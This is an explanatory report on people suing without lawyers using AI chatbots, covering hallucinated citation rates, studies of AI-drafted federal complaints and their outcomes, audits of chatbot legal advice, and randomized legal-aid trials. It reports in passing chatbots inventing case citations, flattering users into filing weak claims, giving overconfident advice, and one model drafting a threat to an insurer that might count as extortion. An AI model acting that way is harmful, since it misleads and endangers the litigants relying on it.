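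The last column below is calculated from their rates. If a model invents each citation independently with probability *r*, a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fake with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Free ChatGPT model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 10 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.2% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.6% | 49% |

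A complaint that cites two cases would have a 13% chance of containing a fake citation if drafted with GPT-5.1. This calculation treats citations as independent, but fakes probably cluster in briefs on obscure questions. Fewer briefs would therefore contain a fake than the table suggests, and those that did would contain more of them.

The rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is surprising and too large to be chance. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Later courts had cited GPT-3.5's typical case more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, that figure was as low as 105. A little-known case may suit the argument better, but it is harder for the tenant to check.

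These rates could be higher or lower than what she would get today. The researchers wrote their tasks to resemble filings that had already gone wrong in court, which may be harder than average. But they didn't count false quotations or misdescribed cases, so the total error rate was higher than 6.6%. GPT-5.1 is also a year old, and the test didn't include the newer models OpenAI has released since. Charlotin's falling counts would fit an improvement during 2026.

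Specialist legal research tools have also hallucinated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% in products that look up sources before they answer. Those rates are the share of answers with a hallucination, including answers that misdescribe real cases, so they don't show that the paid products invented more cases than ChatGPT did. The figures are also old.

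### Is the remedy realistic?

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, often sees people without lawyers get the wrong advice from ChatGPT about what their case is worth. She told Kim it was as if "Dr. Google" had a law degree. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the case could justify. When Goddard asked whether the number came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …". Goddard then explained the law and proposed a smaller sum.

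The demand came up in settlement talks, so someone who read only the complaint might have missed the problem. This account also comes from one judge, although she describes a pattern rather than an isolated case.

A chatbot might overestimate what a case is worth for two reasons. News reports and legal websites cover the million-dollar verdicts, while most settlements are private, so a model's training data contains much more about unusually large awards. The chatbot also has only the plaintiff's account, whereas a lawyer would ask about facts that could weaken the claim, such as whether there was a wet-floor sign.

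An inflated number can hurt someone with a good case. The tenant can get at most $18,000 for her deposit, and only if the judge finds bad faith and awards the full penalty. Suppose she has a 70% chance of winning the deposit and, if she wins, a 20% chance of also getting the full penalty. Her claim is then worth 0.7 × ($6,000 + 0.2 × $12,000), or $5,880, before she counts her costs and a year of her time. If the landlord offers $5,500, she should probably take it, but the offer will seem insultingly low if a chatbot has told her to expect $18,000.

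She might also ask for $50,000 because the chatbot added emotional distress and punitive damages. That would change her case from a limited civil case to an unlimited one, which has a higher filing fee, and she is very unlikely to win those damages.

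## Do people who draft with AI do better in court?

So far there is no sign that people who draft with AI do better in court, but the evidence is limited and none of it comes from Santa Clara or San Francisco. The Stanford researchers have no data on how the cases they examined ended. The best figures come from federal courts, which hold complaints to a stricter standard than California courts do. The facts in a federal complaint must make the claim plausible, while a California judge ruling on a demurrer accepts the stated facts even if they seem unlikely.

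Self-represented plaintiffs rarely win in federal court, whether or not their complaints look AI-drafted, but judges dismiss the cases that look AI-drafted somewhat more often. AI may not be the cause, because people with weak claims may be more likely to draft with it.

### Scoring complaints by their style

The main comparison comes from *The New Pro Se*, a May 2026 paper by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami. In about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, he found much the same surge in self-represented plaintiffs as Shah and Levy did. He also examined the text of 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed since fiscal year 2018. All were civil rights cases or "other statutory" cases (a broad category of suits under federal statutes), two categories in which self-representation had grown especially fast.

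He ranked each complaint by percentile on three features typical of chatbot writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain marker words and a wider range of vocabulary than most people use. He flagged a complaint if its three ranks averaged above 75.

Some people write this way without any help, so the score also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson counts only the increase over that earlier level. By this measure, 13.9% of freely drafted complaints written after ChatGPT's release show signs of AI. For form complaints, where the court's wording takes up much of the page, the figure is 4.3%. With stricter or looser cutoffs, the figure for freely drafted complaints ranges from 10.3% to 15.4%.

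As evidence that the score picks up AI use, he shows that the flagged share rose along with the number of weekly ChatGPT users. This is weak support, since almost any two things that grew between 2023 and 2025 would match about as well. A better check is how often the three features occur together. Before ChatGPT, about 2% of complaints ranked high on all three, 1.3 times the rate expected by chance. Afterward about 8% did, 2.6 times the rate expected by chance. If people's writing habits had merely drifted, there would be little reason for the overlap to grow relative to chance.

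The score still makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged 17.5% of the freely drafted complaints whose cases had finished, but the net figure of 13.9% suggests that roughly a fifth of those flagged may have been written without AI. The unflagged group must include people who used a chatbot for research or thoroughly rewrote its draft. So the study compares people whose complaints look conspicuously like a chatbot's work with everyone else, including careful AI users.

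### Who filed the flagged complaints?

The typical flagged complaint has 6.0 citations to cases, statutes and regulations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for unflagged complaints from the same period. Among form complaints, however, the flagged ones have fewer citations. These counts don't show whether the citations are real or relevant.

The plaintiff's name was new to the sample in 79.4% of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in a state court or over another kind of dispute, but the result counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants produce most of the AI-drafted complaints.

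There is no good evidence that plaintiffs who drafted with AI were poorer than other self-represented plaintiffs. Courts had waived the fee in 27.3% of cases flagged as AI-drafted and 24.4% of unflagged ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Judging by first names, women may have filed a slightly larger share of the flagged complaints, but that result is borderline.

The flagged share also varied by region, from 33.3% in the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several nearby states, to 14.9% in the Ninth, which includes California. The Ninth Circuit figure is surprisingly low compared with Stanford's 72% for self-represented litigants in Santa Clara. The two studies measure AI use differently and cover different years, so the contrast may be weak evidence about Californians.

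### How their cases ended

The table covers freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. The first three rows are based on 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged finished cases. The last row is based on the 47 flagged and 333 unflagged cases in which the court entered a judgment clearly for one side.

| Outcome | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
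| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case ended later, up to a judgment on a motion | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

"Dismissed" here includes cases the plaintiff neglected, cases over which the court had no jurisdiction, and a large group recorded only as "other". It excludes settlements and cases the plaintiff withdrew. Most of the gap comes from the "other" group, so we can't tell from these data what was wrong with the complaints.

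The dismissal rates differ by 7.5 percentage points. Given the sample sizes, the true difference is plausibly between about 2 and 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference in early endings.

The win rates are much less informative. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases and 28 of the 333 unflagged ones. One more win would have given the flagged group the higher rate. *The New Pro Se* is therefore consistent with AI improving a person's chance of winning, reducing it or making no difference.

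None of these comparisons adjusts for other differences between the two groups. Cohen-Sasson controlled for district and case type when he studied how many people sue without lawyers, but not when he compared outcomes. Since the flagged share varies so much by region, some of the gap could come from judges in some places dismissing cases more readily.

### Recent cases and early dismissals

Timing could also produce part of the gap. AI drafting grew throughout the period, so flagged complaints are newer on average. The study includes only finished cases, and a quick dismissal is one of the few ways a new case can have finished.

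Suppose AI makes no difference. Suppose also that courts dismiss half of all cases within six months, that the other half end in some other way after 18 months, and that a researcher collects the data at the end of 2025.

- Of 1,000 unflagged complaints, 800 date from early 2023 and 200 from early 2025. All 800 older cases have finished, 400 of them by dismissal. Only 100 of the newer cases have finished, all by dismissal. That makes 500 dismissals in 900 finished cases, or 56%.
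- Of 200 flagged complaints, 100 date from early 2023 and 100 from early 2025. By the same reasoning, there are 100 dismissals in 150 finished cases, or 67%.

The flagged group looks 11 points worse, although every complaint had the same chance of dismissal. The real difference in age is probably smaller than in this example, but so is the gap that needs explaining. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem and says longer follow-up will help. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same month, once nearly all of them have finished, would mostly remove the problem.

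### What if weaker claims attract AI?

Even with complete data, comparing litigants who drafted with AI to those who didn't wouldn't show how AI affected their cases, because litigants chose whether to use it and the two groups may have had different claims.

In the invented example below, using AI lowers the chance of dismissal from 40% to 35% for a strong claim and from 80% to 75% for a weak one. But 65% of people who use AI have weak claims, compared with 35% of people who don't use it.

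| Type of claim | Dismissed, drafted with AI | Dismissed, drafted without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 49 of 140 (35%) | 520 of 1,300 (40%) |
| Weak | 195 of 260 (75%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| All | 244 of 400 (61%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) |

The bottom row is almost exactly what Cohen-Sasson found. AI made dismissal less likely for both kinds of claim, but a reader who saw only that row would conclude the opposite. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

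There are good reasons to expect some selection of this kind. Drafting with a chatbot takes less work, so even a doubtful claim can seem worth filing. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so someone who describes a grievance that the law doesn't cover may get encouragement and a finished complaint, where a lawyer would have told them to drop it.

The example works only if weak claims are nearly twice as common among AI users, and it's hard to know whether the real difference is that large. A smaller difference could be enough if the age of the cases explains some of the gap.

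AI may also have made some complaints worse. Federal judges look for specific facts, and a chatbot can fill pages with legal citations while leaving out what happened to the plaintiff. The tenant's complaint about her deposit lost its most useful details this way. *The New Pro Se* discusses all of these explanations and concludes that its data can't separate them. A researcher could begin to do so by having lawyers grade the strength of the underlying claims or, better, by offering a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of a group of people who are about to sue.

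### Have results changed since ChatGPT?

Shah and Levy compared how all self-represented cases ended before and after ChatGPT's release, rather than sorting cases by whether the plaintiff seemed to use AI.

| How the case ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | about 60% | about 63% |
| The two sides settled | about 20% | about 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
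| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy expected easier drafting to bring in weaker cases, but they see little evidence of that here and describe outcomes as unchanged. Georgetown Law sees the same figures as good news, saying self-represented litigants are "losing 6% less" and settling 3% more often. Those are percentage-point changes. In relative terms, the share of cases they lost fell by nearly a third and the share they settled rose by about 15%.

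"Unchanged" is too strong, because these shares are based on several thousand cases a quarter and chance alone is unlikely to have moved them by three to six points. But Georgetown leaves out the rise in dismissals, which are usually defeats too. The combined share of dismissals and losses fell from 79% to 76%, and settlements made up the difference. That is a modest improvement if the settlements were worth having, but the data don't show whether defendants paid a fair sum or just enough to end the case.

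The drop in losses may also have little to do with how plaintiffs fare. The figures appear to cover cases with a self-represented party on either side, and defendants without lawyers often lose by default. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 18.5% of the total in 2015 to 2022 to 8.8% in 2025, because so many more plaintiffs were suing on their own. If defendants lost 60% of the time and plaintiffs 10% in both periods, the overall share of losses would still fall from about 19% to 14%, nearly the whole drop that Shah and Levy report. Those two rates are invented, but separate figures for plaintiffs and defendants would show whether plaintiffs are losing less often.

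### The correction for pending cases

Shah and Levy corrected for cases that were still open, which Cohen-Sasson did not do. They looked only at the first 180 days after filing, as they did when counting docket entries. This makes the two periods comparable because it leaves out a 2016 case that settled after two years, just as it would a similar case from 2025.

With this correction, the shares describe only cases that end quickly. Before ChatGPT, about 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter did so, roughly a third of those filed. The table omits the slower two-thirds, which probably include most of the cases that reached trial. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports the last row as self-represented litigants winning fewer than 1% of cases. Their win rate across all cases could well be higher, since few people can win a contested lawsuit in six months.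 The figure of less than 1% also isn't comparable with Cohen-Sasson's win rates of 6.4% and 8.4%, which leave out every case that ended without a judgment for either side.

The two studies are compatible. If judges dismiss flagged complaints 7.5 percentage points more often, and under a fifth of complaints are flagged, the overall dismissal rate rises by little more than one point. Shah and Levy's three-point rise is large enough to include that increase.

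Shares also don't show how many people benefited from going to court. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If most of the additional plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, several hundred more people a quarter reached a settlement, and judges dismissed the cases of well over a thousand more. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on what the settlements were worth and how much of a burden the failed cases placed on everyone involved. Cohen-Sasson adds that some people value having a court consider their complaint even if they lose.

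### One father's case

Amr Abouelmagd is the best-documented example of someone who used AI and won without a lawyer in an American court. The father used ChatGPT in an international custody dispute that reached the Supreme Court. According to Bloomberg Law, he also took advice from friends and court clerks.

In August 2025, the father in *Abdelrahman Abouelmagd v. Semeniuk* asked the federal court in Brooklyn to send his three children back to Canada under the Hague Convention, a treaty on children whom one parent has taken to another country or kept there. On October 31, Judge Orelia Merchant (2025) ruled for him, finding that the children's home was in Canada and that their mother had kept them in New York in breach of his custody rights.

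The mother asked for a pause while she appealed. Merchant (2025) refused in *Abouelmagd v. Semeniuk*, explaining that a Canadian court would decide custody. The mother eventually took her request to the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied it on December 3 (*Tetiana Semeniuk, Applicant v. Abdelrahman Abouelmagd*, 2025). Sotomayor's order left in place the victory Abouelmagd had already won in Brooklyn and didn't address how he had prepared his case.

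Several features of the case suited a person working with a chatbot. Under the treaty, courts must act quickly and discovery isn't required. Both parents also agreed that the judge could decide on their written submissions, so much of the work was writing. He faced no opposing lawyer, and his own Canadian lawyer wrote to the court about collecting the children. ChatGPT may have helped him present his evidence, but he already had material it couldn't have supplied, including the family's lease in British Columbia and Canadian police records.

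Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026) describes how Matthew Brown defended himself, largely without a lawyer, against the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces investment laws. He used a network of AI models and agents for research, drafting, discovery and testing his own arguments. The judge ruled against him on liability before trial, and in late September 2026 the penalty was still undecided. Brown writes that his case doesn't establish that AI can replace a lawyer.

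Neither story shows how often AI users win. Reporters are more likely to write about a father who reaches the Supreme Court than about a plaintiff whose case ends after three months, and few litigants publish studies of cases they lost.

### Would the results be the same in a county court?

The early dismissals are the result least likely to carry over to state court. Federal judges screen many self-represented complaints for frivolous claims and must dismiss cases outside their limited jurisdiction. A California superior court can hear almost any civil dispute, and a defective complaint there usually stands until the defendant objects. If the tenant's landlord never responds, a clear complaint that states the correct amount and cites the correct statute may be nearly all she needs for a default judgment. AI could help more in cases like hers than in a federal civil rights suit against a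 city with its own lawyers.

If the landlord hires a lawyer who files a demurrer, the plaintiff's position is closer to that of the federal plaintiffs. But she would probably get a chance to amend her complaint, so a dismissal rate measured at a single point in time would be misleading in California too.

Weak claims may be split differently between AI users and other litigants in Santa Clara than in the federal sample. People with flagged complaints were a minority in that sample and may have been unusual in ways that affected their results. In Santa Clara, 72% of self-represented complaints show signs of AI, so the unusual group is the people who don't use it, who might be older, more experienced or more cautious. If flagged complaints in the county did better or worse than the rest, those traits could be the reason.

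The federal outcome data also end in 2025, and people who sued in 2026 had better models. Those models may leave out fewer facts, but they may also lead more people with doubtful claims to sue.

The Stanford team has already scored the county complaints, which is the hard part of an outcome study. In a year or two, researchers could look up how each case ended and compare flagged and unflagged complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in the same month over the same kind of dispute. They would need to record defaults, successful demurrers, amended complaints and settlements separately, because court records don't show a win for a tenant who gets her $6,000 back in a settlement.

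## Can AI stand in for a lawyer when a person cannot afford one?

A chatbot can do part of a lawyer's work in a small civil case, mainly explaining and writing. It is weaker at finding out what a client hasn't mentioned, and it can't take responsibility for a deadline or speak at a hearing. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial showing whether people who use a chatbot for a legal problem end up better off than similar people who don't.

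### The lawyer's work, task by task

A lawyer who took the tenant's deposit case would first ask whether she should sue at all. That depends on whether the landlord can pay, how long she can wait, and whether she would rather have $6,000 soon from small claims court than a chance at $18,000 next year. A chatbot can set out these choices if she asks about them, but people often ask a narrower question. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had attorneys review chatbot conversations, including some about a homeowner who wanted to stop a foreclosure sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and other models suggested ways to stop it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney said a lawyer would first look at the owner's finances, and might find that delay was useful only to give the owner time to sell the house at a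 better price.

The tenant must then choose a claim and a defendant. A chatbot will probably name the deposit statute, but it can apply the law only to the facts it has. In a small experiment described in *LexPilot* (2026), sixteen undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote requests for legal help from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the eight others included 68.1%, although their requests were nearly as long. People remember their own disputes better than a stranger's, so the tenant might do better. But if she doesn't mention that the lease names a different company from the one that wrote to her, the chatbot may name the wrong defendant. Uploading the lease would reduce that risk.

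Deadlines are easy to calculate, but missing one can lose the case. A chatbot can work out that the landlord's answer is due 30 days after service, and some can send reminders, but the tenant has to give it the correct service date. A tool that is right 95% of the time is good enough for a first draft but not for a deadline like this. There is little evidence on how often chatbots get court deadlines wrong.

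A chatbot can help gather evidence by turning a pile of messages and photographs into a timeline, listing what is missing and drafting requests for the landlord's records, but it can't interview the cleaner. It may also fail to ask about things the client doesn't think are important. A personal injury attorney in Escher and colleagues' study noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and an early DeepSeek model didn't ask a car accident victim about neurological injuries. In the attorney's experience, clients tend to talk about broken bones instead.

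The evidence on negotiation is discouraging. The attorneys found that some chatbots suggested opening demands that were too low, and the store customer Judge Goddard met wanted far too much. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, wrote a letter threatening to report an insurer to the state regulator. One attorney said lawyers can't make that threat, and it might count as extortion. Chatbots seem more useful for getting through a difficult conversation. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British legal charity JUSTICE, describes someone who asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about tax on a former home.

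In court, the tenant has to speak for herself. She can rehearse with a chatbot, as people in Judge Braswell's court do, but rehearsing can't prepare her for a document she hasn't seen.

Federal filings also suggest that chatbots replace a lawyer's drafting more than the rest of the job. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, self-representation grew most in suits that require a lot of drafting, and lawyers have not lost much federal work so far. *The New Pro Se* found that civil rights filings by lawyers increased as well.

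### How good is a chatbot's legal advice?

Escher and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the largest recent test. They collected 65 court decisions about people who had practiced law without a license in immigration, bankruptcy, foreclosure, personal injury and family cases. They rewrote each client's situation as a first-person story with three requests, such as drafting a court paper, and sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. With repetitions, the models produced 26,910 replies.

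The replies gave legal advice 58% of the time, meaning they applied the law to the person's own situation instead of explaining it in general. Newer models did this more often. About 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or legal aid group, but in the typical model that share fell by 12.6 percentage points from the first reply to the second.

These figures measure how readily the models give advice, not how good it is. The evidence on quality is the opinion of four attorneys, who each read ten conversations. They found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous. In immigration cases, some suggested steps could draw the attention of officials who want to deport the person. The attorneys did like some things, such as the lists of resources and the encouragement to seek help.

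The attorneys' criticisms are specific enough to take seriously, but the test can't show that a person would have been better off without the chatbot. Nobody graded a human lawyer's advice on the same problems, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's replies. The imaginary client sent the same three messages regardless of the replies, so when a chatbot asked a good question, the client didn't answer it. The test therefore probably understates the help a cooperative user could get. Some of the models were years old, and the companies have released newer ones since the team chose its sample in July 2026.

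Newer models give more specific legal answers than older ones did. In an early test, The Open University found chatbot answers too generic to help someone resolve a legal problem, though better at suggesting practical steps outside the law. Escher and colleagues compare answers about a worker who shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it was not a lawyer and gave general information. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro assumed that the worker was in California and warned that the employer could very likely treat this as an immediate resignation. The attorneys now worry that the answers sound too certain. One said that Claude Fable 5's detailed instructions would lead users to go ahead alone in a case they would rarely win.

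Other tests answer only part of the question. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators graded the advice that several chatbots and a human expert gave on a consumer complaint. The chatbots did fairly well, and the evaluators described some of the advice as clear and empathetic but short on procedural detail. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal products against lawyers on 200 American legal research questions typical of private practice, so someone had already decided what to ask.

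Ordinary users seldom question an AI model the way they would a human expert. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyzed about 3,850 queries that members of the public sent to GPT-4 through a Czech legal aid group's experiment in 2023. Only 3.35% of the queries were written as if to a human expert, with the facts of the case, a request for advice and an open question. Another 3.04% were written like search engine queries, and nearly all the rest fell somewhere between.

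Another risk is that people can't easily tell good advice from bad. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments with 288 people who had no legal training. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a chatbot's than on a lawyer's. In the third experiment, participants told the two apart more often than chance, so the preference doesn't seem to come from mistaking one for the other. If people find a chatbot's answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, its failure to ask about their injuries or finances does more damage.

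### What a real trial looks like

Researchers have tested human legal help much more rigorously, by assigning it at random. This avoids a problem with comparing flagged and unflagged complaints, which is that people with weaker claims may be more likely to choose AI. James Greiner of Harvard and two colleagues ran two such trials with people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Everyone could get limited help, such as instruction on filling in court forms, and a randomly chosen group was also offered a legal aid lawyer for the whole case.

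| | Housing Court trial | District Court trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 184 | 129 |
| Help for the comparison group | Form-filling help, plus a lawyer for negotiations on the day of the hearing | Form-filling help |
| Result of offering a full lawyer | No significant difference | About two-thirds kept their homes, against one-third |

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) estimates that lawyers in the Housing Court trial spent 12.4 hours on each person in the full-help group and 1.7 hours on each of the others. The trial had only 184 cases, too few to show that the extra ten hours achieved nothing. A true difference of ten percentage points in the share of people who kept their homes would probably have gone undetected about three times in four, and the authors say they could detect only large effects.

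J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, suggests other reasons. The day-of-hearing program may have been unusually good. Housing specialists also led the mediation sessions forcefully, which may have left the lawyers little room to influence the result. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached court had a hearing with evidence, and the parties settled nearly all the others. In that court, a little help during negotiation may have provided most of the benefit a lawyer could offer.

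The District Court result in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) is more worrying for anyone who hopes a chatbot will be enough. Tenants in the comparison group had help with their paperwork and still lost their homes about twice as often. The sample was only 129 cases, according to J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, but a gap of a third is too big to be chance. Unlike a clinic, a chatbot is available throughout the case and can respond to each new document. But its main strength is still paperwork, and help with paperwork was not enough for those tenants.

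A similar trial of chatbots would be feasible. If a third of tenants keep their homes without AI help and a chatbot raises that share by ten percentage points, researchers would need about 370 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The hard part would be keeping the groups different, because researchers could not stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT. A practical version might compare a well-designed tool with whatever people already use.

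Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, where Greiner is faculty director, has begun a related randomized trial of OpenJustice, an AI tool for legal aid lawyers and staff. *Should AI Dole Out Legal Advice to Lawyers?* (2025), an episode of the lab's podcast, Proof Over Precedent, describes the trial, which was under way in June 2025. It tests whether AI improves their conversations with clients, so it won't show how people fare with a chatbot and no human helper.

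### General chatbots, court tools and AI for human helpers

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT will respond to almost any legal problem, at any hour and in many languages. Self-represented litigants in Santa Clara already seem to use these chatbots widely. But no lawyer has checked that the answers are right for California, let alone for the user's case.

Courts and legal aid groups can build narrower tools, such as guided interviews, which ask a person questions and use the answers to complete a court form. The Suffolk LIT Lab at a Boston law school runs dozens of them. The Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* describes them as putting legal knowledge into a fixed set of rules. A guided interview for breach of contract would ask the tenant whether she had met her obligations under the lease, a statement her chatbot left out.

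Alaska's courts have worked on a probate chatbot with the National Center for State Courts, according to the State Justice Institute. In California, tenants in Los Angeles can respond to an eviction suit through the website Answertool.org. A Stanford team is piloting an AI tool there that collects information from litigants and directs them to suitable legal help, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

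David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor on that project, wants courts to have tools like this, preferably ones that don't depend on complex legal reasoning. Simpler tools would avoid many of the errors the Berkeley attorneys found, but they would also leave out many people. An eviction tool, for example, wouldn't help the tenant with a deposit claim. According to Stanford HAI, Engstrom also points out that the country has 14,000 local court jurisdictions without standard technology, so a tool that works in one may not work in another.

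The third option is to give the AI to a human helper. New York's Legal Aid Society built a chatbot for the paralegals on its eviction helpline, according to Columbia University's *AI for Justice*. The paralegals can look up an answer during a call without waiting for a supervisor, and use their training to decide whether it fits the caller's situation. In California, the Stanford Legal Design Lab is exploring a tool to help volunteers spot a tenant's defenses and complete the state's eviction answer form.

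This arrangement handles missing facts best, because a paralegal can hear hesitation in a caller's voice and ask another question. But it is limited by the number of helpers. The New York helpline has 15 paralegals in a city with more than 127,000 eviction cases a year. If each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent an hour on each case, they could reach 19% of those cases. If the chatbot cut the time to 40 minutes, they could reach 28%, which would be a large improvement but would still leave most tenants without a call.

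### Who is using chatbots for legal problems?

The best survey of chatbot use in legal disputes is British. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab questioned 3,287 people through an online panel between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 with a recent legal dispute, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. The figure was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although young people didn't have more legal problems. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and to have a job.

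Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, users consulted 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, so most seem to have had somewhere else to turn. But they were less likely to have asked a solicitor (34% compared with 45%). Some may have decided that a chatbot was enough, while others may have had smaller problems or less money.

The true British share was probably lower, because an online panel leaves out people who don't use the internet. The share may be higher in the United States now. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows that chatbot use for any purpose grew from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in February 2026.

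There is little evidence on how willingness to use AI for legal tasks varies with income. A law firm's survey, published by Stacker, found that 29% of Americans earning under $50,000 rejected AI for any legal task, compared with 8% of those earning $150,000 or more. The firm's interest in finding that people distrust AI wouldn't explain the gap between income groups. Better-off people may feel more able to spot a mistake or recover from one. If the pattern is real, the people with the least access to lawyers are also the most reluctant to use AI instead.

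*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that most people trust AI's information on legal matters at least somewhat, and that trust rises slightly with age. Older people may be less likely to try a chatbot, but those who do may be a little less suspicious of it.

There is even less evidence about people who speak little English. A chatbot could help them more than almost anyone else, because they may find court forms and legal aid websites hard to use at all. Some groups are building tools for them. Proof Over Precedent's *Navigating Workplace Justice Through an AI Lens* describes Reclamo AI, which helps workers, especially immigrants, claim unpaid wages and find a local advocate. To learn whether general chatbots reach people who speak little English, researchers would need to survey them in their own languages.

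Many people who can't afford a lawyer earn too much for legal aid. In 2026, an individual could earn at most $19,950 to qualify for help from groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid. California's limit is higher, at about $32,000. A tenant in San Jose who earns $45,000 wouldn't qualify under either limit and would struggle to pay a lawyer for a contested case. Chatbots may help people like her most, but they wouldn't show up in fee waiver records or poverty statistics.

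### The people being sued

A study of complaints can't show what AI does for defendants, who often need help more urgently. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords and about 14% of tenants had lawyers, according to Stanford University. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment. The imbalance in legal representation is even greater in debt suits.

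A chatbot could explain to a defendant who asks that the papers taped to the door are a lawsuit and that the time to respond is short. It could tell someone sued over an old credit card to check whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debt buyer can prove it owns the account. Even a clumsy answer filed with the court can prevent a default, so simple help may benefit a defendant more than a plaintiff.

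But many defendants don't ask anyone for help. The Massachusetts trials didn't include them, because everyone in those trials had already contacted legal aid. In the Housing Court trial, only one case ended in a judgment against the tenant for failing to appear. Getting a frightened person to respond at all is a different problem from giving them good advice, and better language models may not solve it.

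Bernal and Caspi (2026) registered a Los Angeles trial of ways to help more tenants take part in their eviction cases, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*. They planned to include 20,000 cases and use the last digit of the case number to decide what each tenant would receive. The options are a redesigned notice, online access to the case documents, a link for filing an answer electronically, and text message reminders. About 40% of tenants file an answer now, and the trial would probably detect an increase to just over 43% from the filing link. None of these changes requires a chatbot, so the results will be a useful benchmark for AI tools that cost more to build and check.

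Courts can also use AI to protect defendants without requiring them to do anything. The same Stanford team is piloting a tool in Los Angeles that helps staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment. It could protect someone who never responded to the lawsuit, but only against a defective claim. A tenant with a good defense that isn't in the landlord's papers would still lose.

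The other side can use AI too, as Georgetown Law warns about debt collectors. Engstrom notes in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that people without lawyers often face institutions such as banks. Defendants could also use AI, but that helps little when few of them respond.

### Is some help better than none?

Optimists judge AI against the help people get now rather than against a lawyer they cannot afford. Groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of eligible people who ask for help, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. Demetrios Karis, who teaches design at Bentley University, argues in a Thomson Reuters article that "doing nothing is not a neutral choice." He compares withholding AI from people without lawyers to withholding medicine because of side effects.

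The medical comparison also weakens his argument, because regulators expect trials before they approve a drug. Bad legal advice can leave a person worse off than no advice. Suppose a chatbot raises the tenant's chance of recovering $6,000 from 40% to 50%, but brings a 5% risk of a mistake that costs her $2,000. On average she gains $600 and loses $100, so she should use it. With the same error rate, an immigrant who files the wrong form could face deportation, and a better average outcome would not make up for that. Whether some help is better than none depends on how bad the worst mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it, so the risk is much more reasonable in a deposit claim than in an immigration case.

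Sceptics also fear a two-tier system, in which people with money get lawyers who use AI and everyone else gets only AI. Legislators might then see less reason to fund legal aid. Access to chatbots may also be tiered. In July 2026, Anthropic gave free users Claude Haiku 4.5 by default, while its top paid model was Claude Fable 5. In Escher and colleagues' test, Fable 5 gave specific legal advice at a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than Haiku 4.5 did. The attorneys' reviews suggest that more advice isn't always better, but people who can't pay may not be able to choose between the models.

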